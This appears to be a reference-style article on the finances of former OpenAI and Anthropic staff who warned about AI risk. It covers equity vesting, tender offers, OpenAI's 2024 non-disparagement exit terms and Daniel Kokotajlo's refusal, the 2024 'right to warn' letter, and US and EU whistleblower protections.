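# Former AI company employees who gave up or made money when they warned about AI

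## How AI company staff are paid, and why it bears on their warnings

Since 2024, several people have left leading artificial intelligence companies and warned the public that the technology is dangerous, in some cases that it could kill everyone. The best known worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or at Anthropic, a rival founded in 2021 by former OpenAI researchers, which makes Claude. Some gave up or risked money to leave or to speak freely. Others made money afterwards, in one case by running an investment fund based on a published forecast.

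Journalists, critics and the warners themselves treat these gains and losses as evidence of whether to trust a warning. A researcher who gave up millions seems more sincere than one who manages a fund and may have a financial motive. People disagree about whether listeners should reason this way, and whether the gains and losses are evidence about the danger itself. The answer depends largely on the kind of money involved, and therefore on how the companies that build the most capable AI systems pay their current and former employees.

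### Equity

Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic earn more from equity, an ownership or profit share in the company, than from salary. Salaries for many roles at OpenAI begin above $200,000. Stock pay there averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Fore (2026) relays in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. Stock pay came to about 46% of the company's revenue. The closest precedent Fore gives is Google just before it went public in the early 2000s, when stock pay averaged about $250,000 per employee after adjusting for inflation, one-sixth as much.

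Anthropic's figures are similar in scale. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts the average cost of an employee at $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, close to $1.3 million a year. Staff had already built up much more wealth than that. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its employees held about 1.8 billion stock options and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards. An option is a right to buy a share at a preset price, which averaged $2.91. The company sold its shares to the public at $83, so a typical option was worth about $80. Together, the options and other awards were worth nearly $250 billion, at a company of around 5,300 people. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*,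 puts the average at more than $40 million per employee.

Early hires raise that average by a lot. An estimated 400 to 600 of them passed $100 million, while someone who joined in the summer of 2026 had far less. So knowing that a warner worked at Anthropic or OpenAI gives little idea of what they stood to lose, which depends more on when they joined than on which company they joined.

### Vesting and the cliff

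Employees earn their promised equity gradually by staying at the company, a process called vesting. Those who leave normally keep what has vested, and the rest goes back to the company. Most technology startups spread a grant over four years and add a vesting cliff, a minimum stay before any of it vests. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the usual version, in which the first quarter of the grant vests all at once after twelve months. Startups have used the cliff for decades to keep people from leaving early.

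Suppose an employee receives a grant worth $6 million over four years, or $1.5 million a year, which matches the OpenAI average. If the share price stays flat and the equity vests monthly after the cliff, how much the employee keeps depends on when they leave and how long the cliff is.

| Leaves after | Twelve-month cliff | Six-month cliff | No cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0 | $0 | $500,000 |
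| 11 months | $0 | $1,375,000 | $1,375,000 |
| 13 months | $1,625,000 | $1,625,000 | $1,625,000 |

Under the usual terms, then, working two more months takes an employee from nothing to more than $1.6 million. The employee who leaves after thirteen months also loses the remaining $4,375,000 of the grant, regardless of the cliff's length. But that sum was pay for three years of work the employee will not do, and anyone who resigns loses it, whatever their reason. A rival employer may well make up the loss with its own grant. Headlines about what a departing researcher "gave up" do not always distinguish this loss from the surrender of equity the person had already earned.

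Vesting cliffs have been getting shorter. OpenAI cut its own from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it would drop the wait altogether. The change was meant to let new employees take risks without fear of being dismissed before their first equity arrived, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Nusca (2025) summarises in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) adds that Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, gave staff that explanation. Nusca's own explanation is competition for researchers. Walker gives much the same explanation, that a company in OpenAI's position would rather have someone leave after six months with a large sum than fail to hire that person.

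Anthropic still had a six-month cliff in September 2026, according to Jacob Coxon, a researcher whom Mills (2026) interviewed for *Scoop*. Coxon resigned from the company with a public warning two months before any of his equity would have vested. If he had spent the same few months at OpenAI under its new rule, he would have left with some vested equity. Two people who resign with the same warning and the same motives can therefore give up very different amounts of money, depending on their company's vesting rules.

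### Tender offers

Holders of vested equity in a private company, one whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, cannot simply sell it for cash to any willing buyer. Two days before Anthropic's listing, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the formal offer document for investors, still stated that there had been "no public market" for the shares.

Staff at such companies instead get an occasional tender offer, an organised sale in which they can sell equity for cash. Sometimes outside investors buy the shares and sometimes the company does. In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion worth from current and former employees, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

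The terms of these sales decide who gets rich in practice, and they have varied widely:

- In December 2024 OpenAI staff could sell up to $10 million each of vested stock to the investor SoftBank. If too many people wanted to sell, current employees came ahead of former ones, as Fortune (2024) reported, so a person who had left might not be able to sell the full amount.
- Anthropic's first buyback, in 2025, was open to former staff, but only to people with at least two years' service. They could sell up to a fifth of their shares and no more than $2 million worth, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation*.
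- By October 2025 OpenAI's cap had risen to $30 million. More than 600 people sold about $6.6 billion of shares, and roughly 75 of them reached the cap, in the Wall Street Journal's figures as Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* repeats them. Those 75 took about a third of the money.
- In February 2026 Anthropic was preparing a sale for "some employees" at a valuation of at least $350 billion, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported.

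A person whom the company shuts out of these sales may own shares worth several million dollars on paper and be unable to use them to pay a mortgage. The shares could fall before there is another chance to sell. They still have some value because the company may one day list on an exchange, but the wait can be long. OpenAI was still private when Anthropic listed, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected OpenAI to list in 2027. If so, someone who left OpenAI in 2024 with no access to tender offers would be unable to sell for about three years. Control over these sales gives a private company a hold over former staff that an ordinary employer lacks, and it is part of why OpenAI's exit papers caused such an outcry in 2024.

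A stock market listing loosens a company's hold on its staff. Dina (2026) notes in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. From then on, the market set the share price. In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo asked whether staff would leave, since people who can sell their shares can also afford to quit.

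Rising valuations make it hard to measure how much a former employee gave up. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion at its 2025 buyback and $1.27 trillion at the close of its first day on the Nasdaq, about twenty times as much. A single holding grew by less, because the company issued new shares in between. A report could use the holding's value on the day the employee left or its value today, and the two may differ by a factor of ten or more. Only the earlier figure is of much use in judging the decision to leave, because it is the one the employee knew at the time.

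### What former staff may not say

The agreements that AI company employees sign when they join or leave also limit what they can reveal or say. Two kinds of promise in these agreements matter for warnings, and people often confuse them.

A confidentiality agreement is a promise not to reveal the company's non-public information. It would forbid a former researcher to tell a reporter that an unreleased model had failed an internal safety test, but the researcher could still call the company reckless, as long as they revealed no non-public information.

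A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, and it applies even when the criticism relies only on public facts. It would forbid a researcher to write that the safety policy on the company's own website is too weak. Confidentiality agreements, which are routine in technology companies, protect trade secrets, whereas a non-disparagement clause protects the company's reputation. Someone bound by both can neither disclose confidential evidence of a problem nor publicly criticise the company over it.

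### The charge of hype

A common reply to insiders' warnings is that talk of catastrophe is good for business. On this view, it makes the product seem powerful, which attracts investors and customers, so the warner is advertising the company, knowingly or not. Anthropic's prospectus does tell investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, calls a striking admission from a company that wants shareholders' trust. But the prospectus is poor evidence that such warnings are advertising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot", which is odd if fear sells shares. The charge is easier to test against individuals, because whether they have this motive depends on what they own. Former employees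 who still hold equity have a conflict of interest, since they could gain or lose money depending on what others come to believe. Those who hold none cannot profit from a higher share price. Coxon used this defence, writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and telling Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Equity can also discourage warnings. If a warning leads to strict regulation or frightens off customers, the shares may fall, and a warner who holds them loses money. It is hard to know in advance which effect is larger, so owning shares does not by itself show which way someone is biased.

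### Three questions about credibility

Arguments about whether to believe an insider tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

Pay and forfeiture bear most directly on whether the warner is sincere, meaning that they believe the warning and aren't just using it to get money, attention or revenge.

People who warn about AI can be sincere without being well informed. An office manager who joined Anthropic early might give up $100 million out of real dread, yet have seen no more of the evidence than a newspaper reader. Warners need both access to the evidence and the competence to judge it. A researcher who tests how models behave may know a lot about that but very little about how governments or markets will respond.

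No fact about the speaker can settle whether a warning is right. It can be wrong about the future even if the speaker is sincere and well informed, and it could turn out to be right even if the speaker is cynically talking up the danger to raise a share price.

### The main cases by date

- **April 2024:** Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting and governance, resigns from OpenAI and refuses to sign its exit agreement.
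- **4 June 2024:** Thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies publish an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public.
- **June 2024:** Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, publishes the essay series *Situational Awareness*; he then starts an investment fund.
- **July 2026:** Aschenbrenner's fund comes close to collapse.
- **8 September 2026:** Jacob Coxon announces on X that he is leaving Anthropic and warns of unsafe development, a date that comes from MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

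## Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo is the best-known example of someone who was willing to give up money to warn about AI. He joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024. When he left, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and he expected to lose all his OpenAI equity by refusing. OpenAI backed down about a month later, after the terms became public. People still cite him as the researcher who gave up a fortune to speak, but he probably kept the equity.

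### Why he left and what he refused to sign

According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Exodus* (2024), Kokotajlo at first explained briefly that he had quit "due to losing confidence" that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In a longer statement on 4 June, which *OpenAI #8* (2024) reprints, he said he had hoped the company would put much more into safety research as its systems became more capable, but that it never did. He told the New York Times that in 2023 he had urged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to "pivot to safety". He said Altman claimed to agree, but that little changed.

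When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company gave him papers that included a non-disparagement clause. From the papers and his exchanges with the company, he understood that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided that his freedom to speak in future mattered more to them than the equity. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his answer.

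In *simeon_c's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, a user called habryka asked Kokotajlo how much equity he had passed up by not signing. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but was probably about 85% of his family's net worth "at least". He confirmed to another user that the family had $15 left for every $85 of equity he was giving up. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, a profile from September 2024, put the equity at approximately $2 million. If both figures are right, the rest of the family's net worth was about $350,000 or less.

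By refusing, he avoided any new obligations, but he still had to keep OpenAI's secrets under the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that when he and others went public that June, his only specific complaint in the New York Times article concerned Microsoft. Some employees believed it had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the agreements staff had signed might explain why the charges were so thin.

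In May, Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, but that he was not yet sure what he would want to say and was "a bit scared of media attention".

### How the exit papers worked

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, made the agreement's terms public on 17 May 2024 and published leaked documents five days later. A holding company administered OpenAI's equity, which then took the form of units, each a claim on a share of future profits. Under that company's founding documents, former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019.

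A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, and many employers ask for one. OpenAI's version also forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation, according to a passage from Piper's first report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Someone who signed could still lose all their equity by later breaking the agreement.

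The secrecy rule barred people who signed from warning colleagues about the terms. Mowshowitz (2024) writes in *OpenAI Fallout* that nobody outside knew of the terms for years because everyone before Kokotajlo had signed and then could not talk about them. This may overstate how alone Kokotajlo was. Piper found that most former employees gave in, but she described at least one other who turned down the first agreement and hired a lawyer.

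OpenAI also gave people little time to sign. In two cases Piper reviewed, the offer expired after seven days, although the original terms allowed 60. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was doing things by the book. The company extended the deadline when people pushed back, according to Mowshowitz, but someone reading the email for the first time would not have known that.

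OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement to keep equity they had already earned, whereas an ordinary severance deal offers new money in return for a signature. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual" in a comment to Vox that Business Insider repeated. A person who drafts such agreements for a living told Mowshowitz that much of what OpenAI did was standard, and that anyone who receives equity should expect a non-disparagement clause. But this person objected to the seven-day deadline and to extending a release of claims into a promise of permanent silence.

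The threat may have been legally weak. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that people who had left without signing could probably keep their units and their freedom to speak if they consulted a lawyer. Those who had already signed were in a worse position. OpenAI dropped the terms soon afterwards, so the argument was never tested. Even a legally weak threat could work, because an employee with a week to decide and most of their savings at stake had to weigh the chance that a court would uphold it.

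### Exclusion from tender offers

OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel the units of the former employee who hired a lawyer. Instead, it told him that if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would still own the units but be unable to sell them.

Exclusion from tender offers could cost him nearly as much as cancellation. The company was unlikely to pay dividends for a long time, so most holders could get money out of their units only through a tender offer. Suppose a holding was worth $2 million in 2024 and its owner saw a 50% chance of being able to sell it another way after five years, such as through a stock market listing. At an unchanged price, the expected payout would be $1 million. If the owner also valued money five years away at 70 cents on the dollar, because they couldn't spend it on a house or a lawyer in the meantime, the holding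 would be worth $700,000 to them. With these numbers, which are invented but not extreme, exclusion would reduce the holding's value to its owner by about two-thirds.

The remaining third was also at risk. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI also claimed a right to buy units back at "fair market value", which it officially put at $0. If the company had used that right against someone it had already excluded, that person would have been left with nothing.

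Exclusion from sales differs from cancellation of units for a holder who can afford to wait. If the company prospers and eventually lists, the units may be worth more than they were on the day the holder left. But exclusion also gives the company a longer hold over people, because the threat returns with every new sale. Mowshowitz advised former staff to sell everything at the next opportunity.

Some of the employees who reached the $30 million limit on share sales in October 2025 moved their leftover shares into charitable investment accounts, Moneywise reports. Even former staff who have no quarrel with OpenAI can find it stressful to hold equity they cannot sell. In July 2026 Ho, a former researcher who had just started his own company, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up OpenAI equity was a "huge proportion of my net worth" and that he was stressed about what would happen to it.

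### What OpenAI's executives knew

OpenAI first told Vox that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Futurism called this a "cryptic denial" that seemed to contradict Kokotajlo's account. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a company never has to carry out a threat if nearly everyone gives in to it.

On 18 May, Altman wrote in response that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that the provision should never have been in any document, and that he was embarrassed by it. He added that he "did not know this was happening" and should have.

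The documents that Piper published four days later made that harder to believe. Altman had signed the holding company's founding papers on 10 April 2023, which gave OpenAI almost unlimited power to take back equity or block its sale. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then the vice-president in charge of personnel, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign the release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know.

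The evidence against Altman is weaker than the evidence against the others. Founding papers are long, and a chief executive may sign them without reading every clause. The letter that Kwon and Yoon signed was short and plain, and its purpose was to make the threat. *OpenAI Fallout* also includes the argument that Altman could hardly have believed departing employees all agreed to lifelong silence in exchange for nothing. That is a good argument if he knew they were all signing, which is part of what he denied. When Vox asked how the clauses got into papers he had signed, OpenAI did not answer directly.

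OpenAI's claim that it was already fixing the problem looks bad for everyone involved. Mowshowitz reports that the company said it noticed the language in February and began changing it in April, but a document dated 29 April has the old terms and Lightcap's signature.

The leaked papers also support Kokotajlo's credibility. They include the 60-day limit and the threat to his units much as he described them, and this was the only part of his story that outsiders could check against company documents.

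### The reversal

On 22 May OpenAI announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated one, and Mowshowitz names Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, as a plausible example. The company then told former staff in a memo, which CNBC saw, that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units" whether or not they had signed. Several former employees publicly confirmed that they had received the memo.

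This was a big concession, made within a week of the first report, but former employees still had reasons to be careful. OpenAI had written that it did not intend to enforce the old clauses, and it could change its mind. Mowshowitz, who is not a lawyer, doubted that the memo was binding without a new contract. The memo also left out tender offers and OpenAI's right to buy units back at its own price. OpenAI told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell in tender offers at the same price "regardless of where they work". Mowshowitz noted that this was not a promise to treat them alike regardless of what they had signed or said. OpenAI has since bought shares from both former and current staff, most recently in August 2026, though that does not show that every critic could take part.

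### Whether Kokotajlo kept his equity

Kokotajlo very probably kept his vested equity. The memo's promise covered people who had refused to sign, and it came before his deadline for signing. He resigned in April, so if the 60 days ran from his departure, they ended on 31 May at the earliest, more than a week after the reversal. OpenAI's statement that it had never taken anyone's vested equity could therefore be literally true in his case, even though he had good reason to expect to lose his.

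Other accounts agree. simeon_c later wrote that Piper's reporting had pushed OpenAI "to give back Daniel's vested units", and some later biographical accounts say Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he still had them. But these accounts are second-hand, and his own statement of 4 June describes the threat and welcomes the change of policy without mentioning what happened to his units. It is therefore not certain that he kept them, and it is unclear whether he has been able to sell any since.

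### Money offered, put at risk and lost

Accounts of this case mix up several sums. OpenAI offered to let Kokotajlo keep about $2 million he had already earned if he signed its exit agreement. Refusing put the whole amount at risk, and he believed he was giving it up, but he probably lost none of it. Any unvested equity and future salary he lost by resigning are separate, since signing would not have saved them.

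Any judgment of Kokotajlo's motives should rest on what he believed in April 2024, because OpenAI's later reversal doesn't change how much he was prepared to give up. What he actually lost matters for other questions, such as how OpenAI treated its critics and whether anyone owed him compensation. *OpenAI Exodus*, written before the reversal, could therefore reasonably report that he "gave up his equity", but someone who writes today that speaking out cost him $2 million is probably mistaken.

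Even if Kokotajlo thought there was only a one-in-four chance that OpenAI would enforce the clause, his expected loss was $500,000, more than all the family's other wealth on the figures above. He might have suspected a bluff, because the clause was legally doubtful and OpenAI had an obvious reason to avoid the publicity of enforcing it. But he seems to have thought a loss much more likely than one in four. Before OpenAI had promised anything, he described the equity on LessWrong as something he had given up.

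The $2 million at stake was most of what Kokotajlo's family had, so losing it would matter far more to him than to an early employee with $100 million. But he was not risking poverty, since a former OpenAI researcher can usually expect to find well-paid work, and he told readers that the family was "doing fine".

He did benefit from refusing. The 85% figure spread widely on social media and made him "a bit of a heroic figure", as simeon_c put it, which presumably helped his later work as a public critic of AI companies. But he probably couldn't have counted on that in April, when the agreement was still secret.

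The people who signed may still have been sincere. When a reader of *OpenAI Fallout* called them greedy, another asked who would pay millions of dollars for the right to post criticism that few people would notice. An employee with no public criticism to make had little to gain by refusing. A later section discusses how much a sacrifice like Kokotajlo's can prove about a warning.

### The same stake at later prices

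OpenAI was worth about $80 billion when Vox published its reports. By 2026 it was worth around $852 billion, according to Tech Brew. A $2 million holding that grew at the same rate would now be worth about $21.3 million.

The real figure is lower because OpenAI has issued new shares since May 2024, which dilutes the old ones. The table shows the result for several levels of dilution, measured as the percentage of today's company that the new shares represent.

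| New shares as part of the company | Value of the original $2 million stake |
|---|---|
| None | $21.3 million |
| 20% | $17.0 million |
| 40% | $12.8 million |

These rough estimates assume that TIME's $2 million figure reflects the $80 billion valuation, and that the old profit units turned into ordinary shares at an even rate when OpenAI restructured. In every row, the equity Kokotajlo was ready to lose would now be worth more than $10 million.

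Kokotajlo was forecasting rapid progress in AI, so he may have expected some of the growth and thought $2 million a low estimate of what the units would eventually be worth. It would still be wrong to say he turned down $10 million or $20 million.

### Proposals to compensate him

Kokotajlo himself wrote on LessWrong, "Yeah idk whether the sacrifice was worth it". Another user asked how his freedom to speak compared with what $2 million in donations could achieve, assuming he would have given the money to good causes. The user habryka thought the refusal was clearly worth it even so, because someone who has promised not to criticise a leading AI company should not hold a senior position in AI safety, especially in policy, and Kokotajlo was well suited to that kind of work. Others objected that habryka was too hard on ordinary confidentiality agreements, which are common and often narrow,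 but at least one of them agreed that secret non-disparagement agreements should rule people out of some roles.

simeon_c had opened the thread by calling the refusal a public service and suggesting that organisations funding AI safety work cover part of Kokotajlo's loss. Full repayment might be too much to ask, but partial repayment would reward him and encourage the next person to refuse. It would also lower the financial cost of refusing, so a later refusal would be weaker evidence of conviction.

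Another user argued for spending the money on a lawsuit against OpenAI. The user thought the threat to take vested equity was unlikely to survive in court, and that a ruling against it would protect every former employee, including those who would never hear of a compensation fund. The ruling would also keep OpenAI from benefiting from the threat. habryka agreed that legal action was probably a slightly better use of the money and guessed that both were worth funding. OpenAI then promised to leave vested units alone, which removed most of the reason for a lawsuit or a fund.

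## The 2024 "right to warn" letter and the pressure to stay silent

Less than two weeks after OpenAI dropped the exit terms that Kokotajlo had refused to sign, he and twelve other insiders asked AI companies for much more. Their open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, called for staff to be free to warn the public about dangerous AI. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report lawbreaking, such as an accountant who reports fraud. They may not protect a researcher who warns that a company is about to release a dangerous model, because often no law forbids the release.

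### Who signed, and what they argued

TIME reported that eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI. The other two came from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Seven people gave their names and six stayed anonymous. Those with jobs at stake were more likely to withhold their names. Four of the five current employees did so, compared with two of the eight former employees.

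Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee to sign by name. He wrote that he had nothing to warn about at either company, but he signed to show that the demands applied to the whole industry, not only to OpenAI.

Three well-known computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Bengio and Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for research that underlies today's AI.

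The signatories listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction, but they offered no new evidence for any of them. They mainly argued that AI companies have a lot of evidence that outsiders lack about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The companies have only weak duties to share some of this with governments, no duty to share it with the public, and "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Until governments oversee the companies properly, the signatories wrote, current and former staff are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". But confidentiality agreements let staff raise concerns only with the companies that may be at fault.

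A reader could accept all of this and still think AI is fairly safe, because the argument depends only on staff being among the first to know if AI were unsafe.

### The four principles

The signatories asked companies to commit voluntarily to four principles. The examples here are invented.

1. Companies will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". A former researcher could write that a company's published safety policy is too weak and still sell shares in its next tender offer.
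2. Companies will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. An engineer who saw colleagues skip a safety test could report it to all three, and could check that the company had no means of tracing the report.
3. Companies will support open criticism and let current and former staff take concerns to the public as well as to those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets. A serving employee could post under her own name that the next model should wait six months, without describing how it works.
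4. Companies will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". Suppose a researcher reported that an unreleased model gave real help with making a biological weapon, and nobody acted. The researcher could then take the test results to a newspaper.

The fourth principle leaves staff free to go straight to the public only until their company has an adequate anonymous process, which they should then use first. This gives the company a reason to set one up.

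### The objection about secrets and trust

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protection in general but thought the letter was a serious mistake. He wrote that disclosing an AI company's confidential information, "however well-intentioned, can be outright dangerous". He thought the letter would let safety staff reveal secrets whenever they judged that they should. He would have been satisfied with a narrower request that covered only discussing risks without revealing confidential material.

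He also worried about trust inside the companies. Staff had long been able to talk in public about AI killing everyone, he said, and company leaders had supported this as long as nobody leaked. He feared that if safety researchers announced that they might publicise what they heard, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and the researchers would know less about the risks they were supposed to watch.

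The letter partly answers Achiam. Its signatories accepted that people reporting risks should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and the third principle protects trade secrets. Achiam's description is therefore too strong for a company with a working anonymous channel. But the signatories did not explain who decides whether a channel is adequate or when it has failed, and in practice that would often be the person with the confidential information.

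OpenAI did not adopt the principles. Its spokeswoman Lindsey Held told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and would keep talking to governments and others. Google declined to comment.

### What the law protects in late 2026

Lawmakers have since acted on parts of the letter, mostly by protecting warnings to officials. Someone who warns the public directly still has much less protection.

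On the first principle, OpenAI had already promised to stop using most non-disparagement clauses before the letter came out. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. SEC rules forbid companies to stop people from reporting possible breaches of securities law. Because the rules cover only securities law, they would help a researcher who thought OpenAI had misled investors about safety, but not one who simply thought its next model was dangerous. OpenAI replied that its policies protected staff who made legally protected disclosures. The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty.

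California has gone furthest on the second principle. Its law SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers only employees whose job includes dealing with critical safety risks. The largest AI developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and tell them what happens to their reports. The law also bans retaliation against them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees don't have to show that the company broke a law, so SB 53 creates a limited right to warn, but it doesn't cover warnings to the press or the public.

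Some members of Congress have tried to limit state laws of this kind. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people than SB 53. It would cover staff who report a failure to deal with a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. They could report to regulators, to Congress or inside the company. If the company punished them for it, they could seek reinstatement and back pay, and an employment contract could not waive these rights. The Act would therefore support part of the third principle, but it too would not create a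 general right to address the public.

The bill's prospects looked poor in the autumn of 2026. In August, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) was still urging Congress to expand the existing proposals. A month later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress lacked consensus and that President Donald Trump still opposed regulation.

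European Union law comes closest to the fourth principle. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and from 2 August 2026 the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Because the Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, ignoring a danger can be a breach. The directive also protects people who go public if official channels fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. Courts can decide whether those conditions hold, which addresses some of Achiam's worry about staff deciding for themselves. It is much less clear how far the directive would help a researcher employed in San Francisco, where most of the relevant staff work.

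### Whom the public does not hear

Contracts and pay affect which insiders speak. If those with the most to lose stay quiet, the public hears from an unrepresentative sample. The quiet ones may be more or less alarmed than those who speak, so their silence doesn't show that insiders as a whole are more alarmed.

In a hypothetical company with 1,000 insiders, half have a lot of equity and never speak publicly about risk. The other half have little equity and all say what they think.

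| | Alarmed among 500 with large holdings | Alarmed among 500 with little equity | True share alarmed | Share alarmed among those who speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent group more alarmed | 300 | 100 | 40% | 20% |
| Silent group less alarmed | 50 | 250 | 30% | 50% |

In the first row, the public hears half as much alarm as there is. This could happen if long-serving staff have the most equity and have also seen the most worrying test results. In the second row, the public hears too much alarm. This could happen if alarmed people tend to quit before they build up much equity, or if being rich makes it easier to believe the work is safe.

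Even among people with little to lose, those who fear a catastrophe have much more reason to speak than those who think the company is behaving well. Suppose that in the second row, half of the 250 alarmed people with little equity speak, but only 10 of the 250 calm ones do. The public then hears 125 warnings and 10 reassurances, so 93% of the people who speak are alarmed, compared with only 30% of everyone at the company. A growing number of warnings from former staff is therefore weak evidence about what most insiders think.

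Some evidence suggests that alarmed people did keep quiet. William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 after working on how to control AI far more capable than people. When readers on LessWrong asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment". In June, soon after OpenAI reversed its policy on non-disparagement agreements, he signed the right to warn letter under his own name. That September, he said in written testimony to a US Senate hearing that it was "plausible that an AGI system could be built in as little as three years", and that such a system could cause catastrophic harm (Saunders, 2024). The order of events suggests that an agreement may have kept him quiet, although he may just have wanted time to think. His case does not show how many others kept quiet.

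Current employees can also face pressure to stay silent. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. If Kokotajlo was right, outsiders see only a filtered sample of the company's research.

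### Warnings by serving staff

By 2026 many more employees were willing to express concern without leaving. In July over a thousand signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the most advanced AI. A 28 July copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names. Anthropic had the most, with 533, followed by OpenAI with 330.

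Some of the personal comments beside the statement were blunt. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", meaning a rapid cycle in which AI builds better AI. Achiam also signed by name, which is consistent with his earlier objection to leaking secrets, since he had not opposed public talk of danger.

Signing the statement was much safer than signing the 2024 letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of several companies had signed it. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories asked governments to act and accused no company of misconduct. Even so, 267 of them, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. Some may have only wanted to avoid attention, but the number suggests that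 company leaders' approval does not make everyone feel free to speak.

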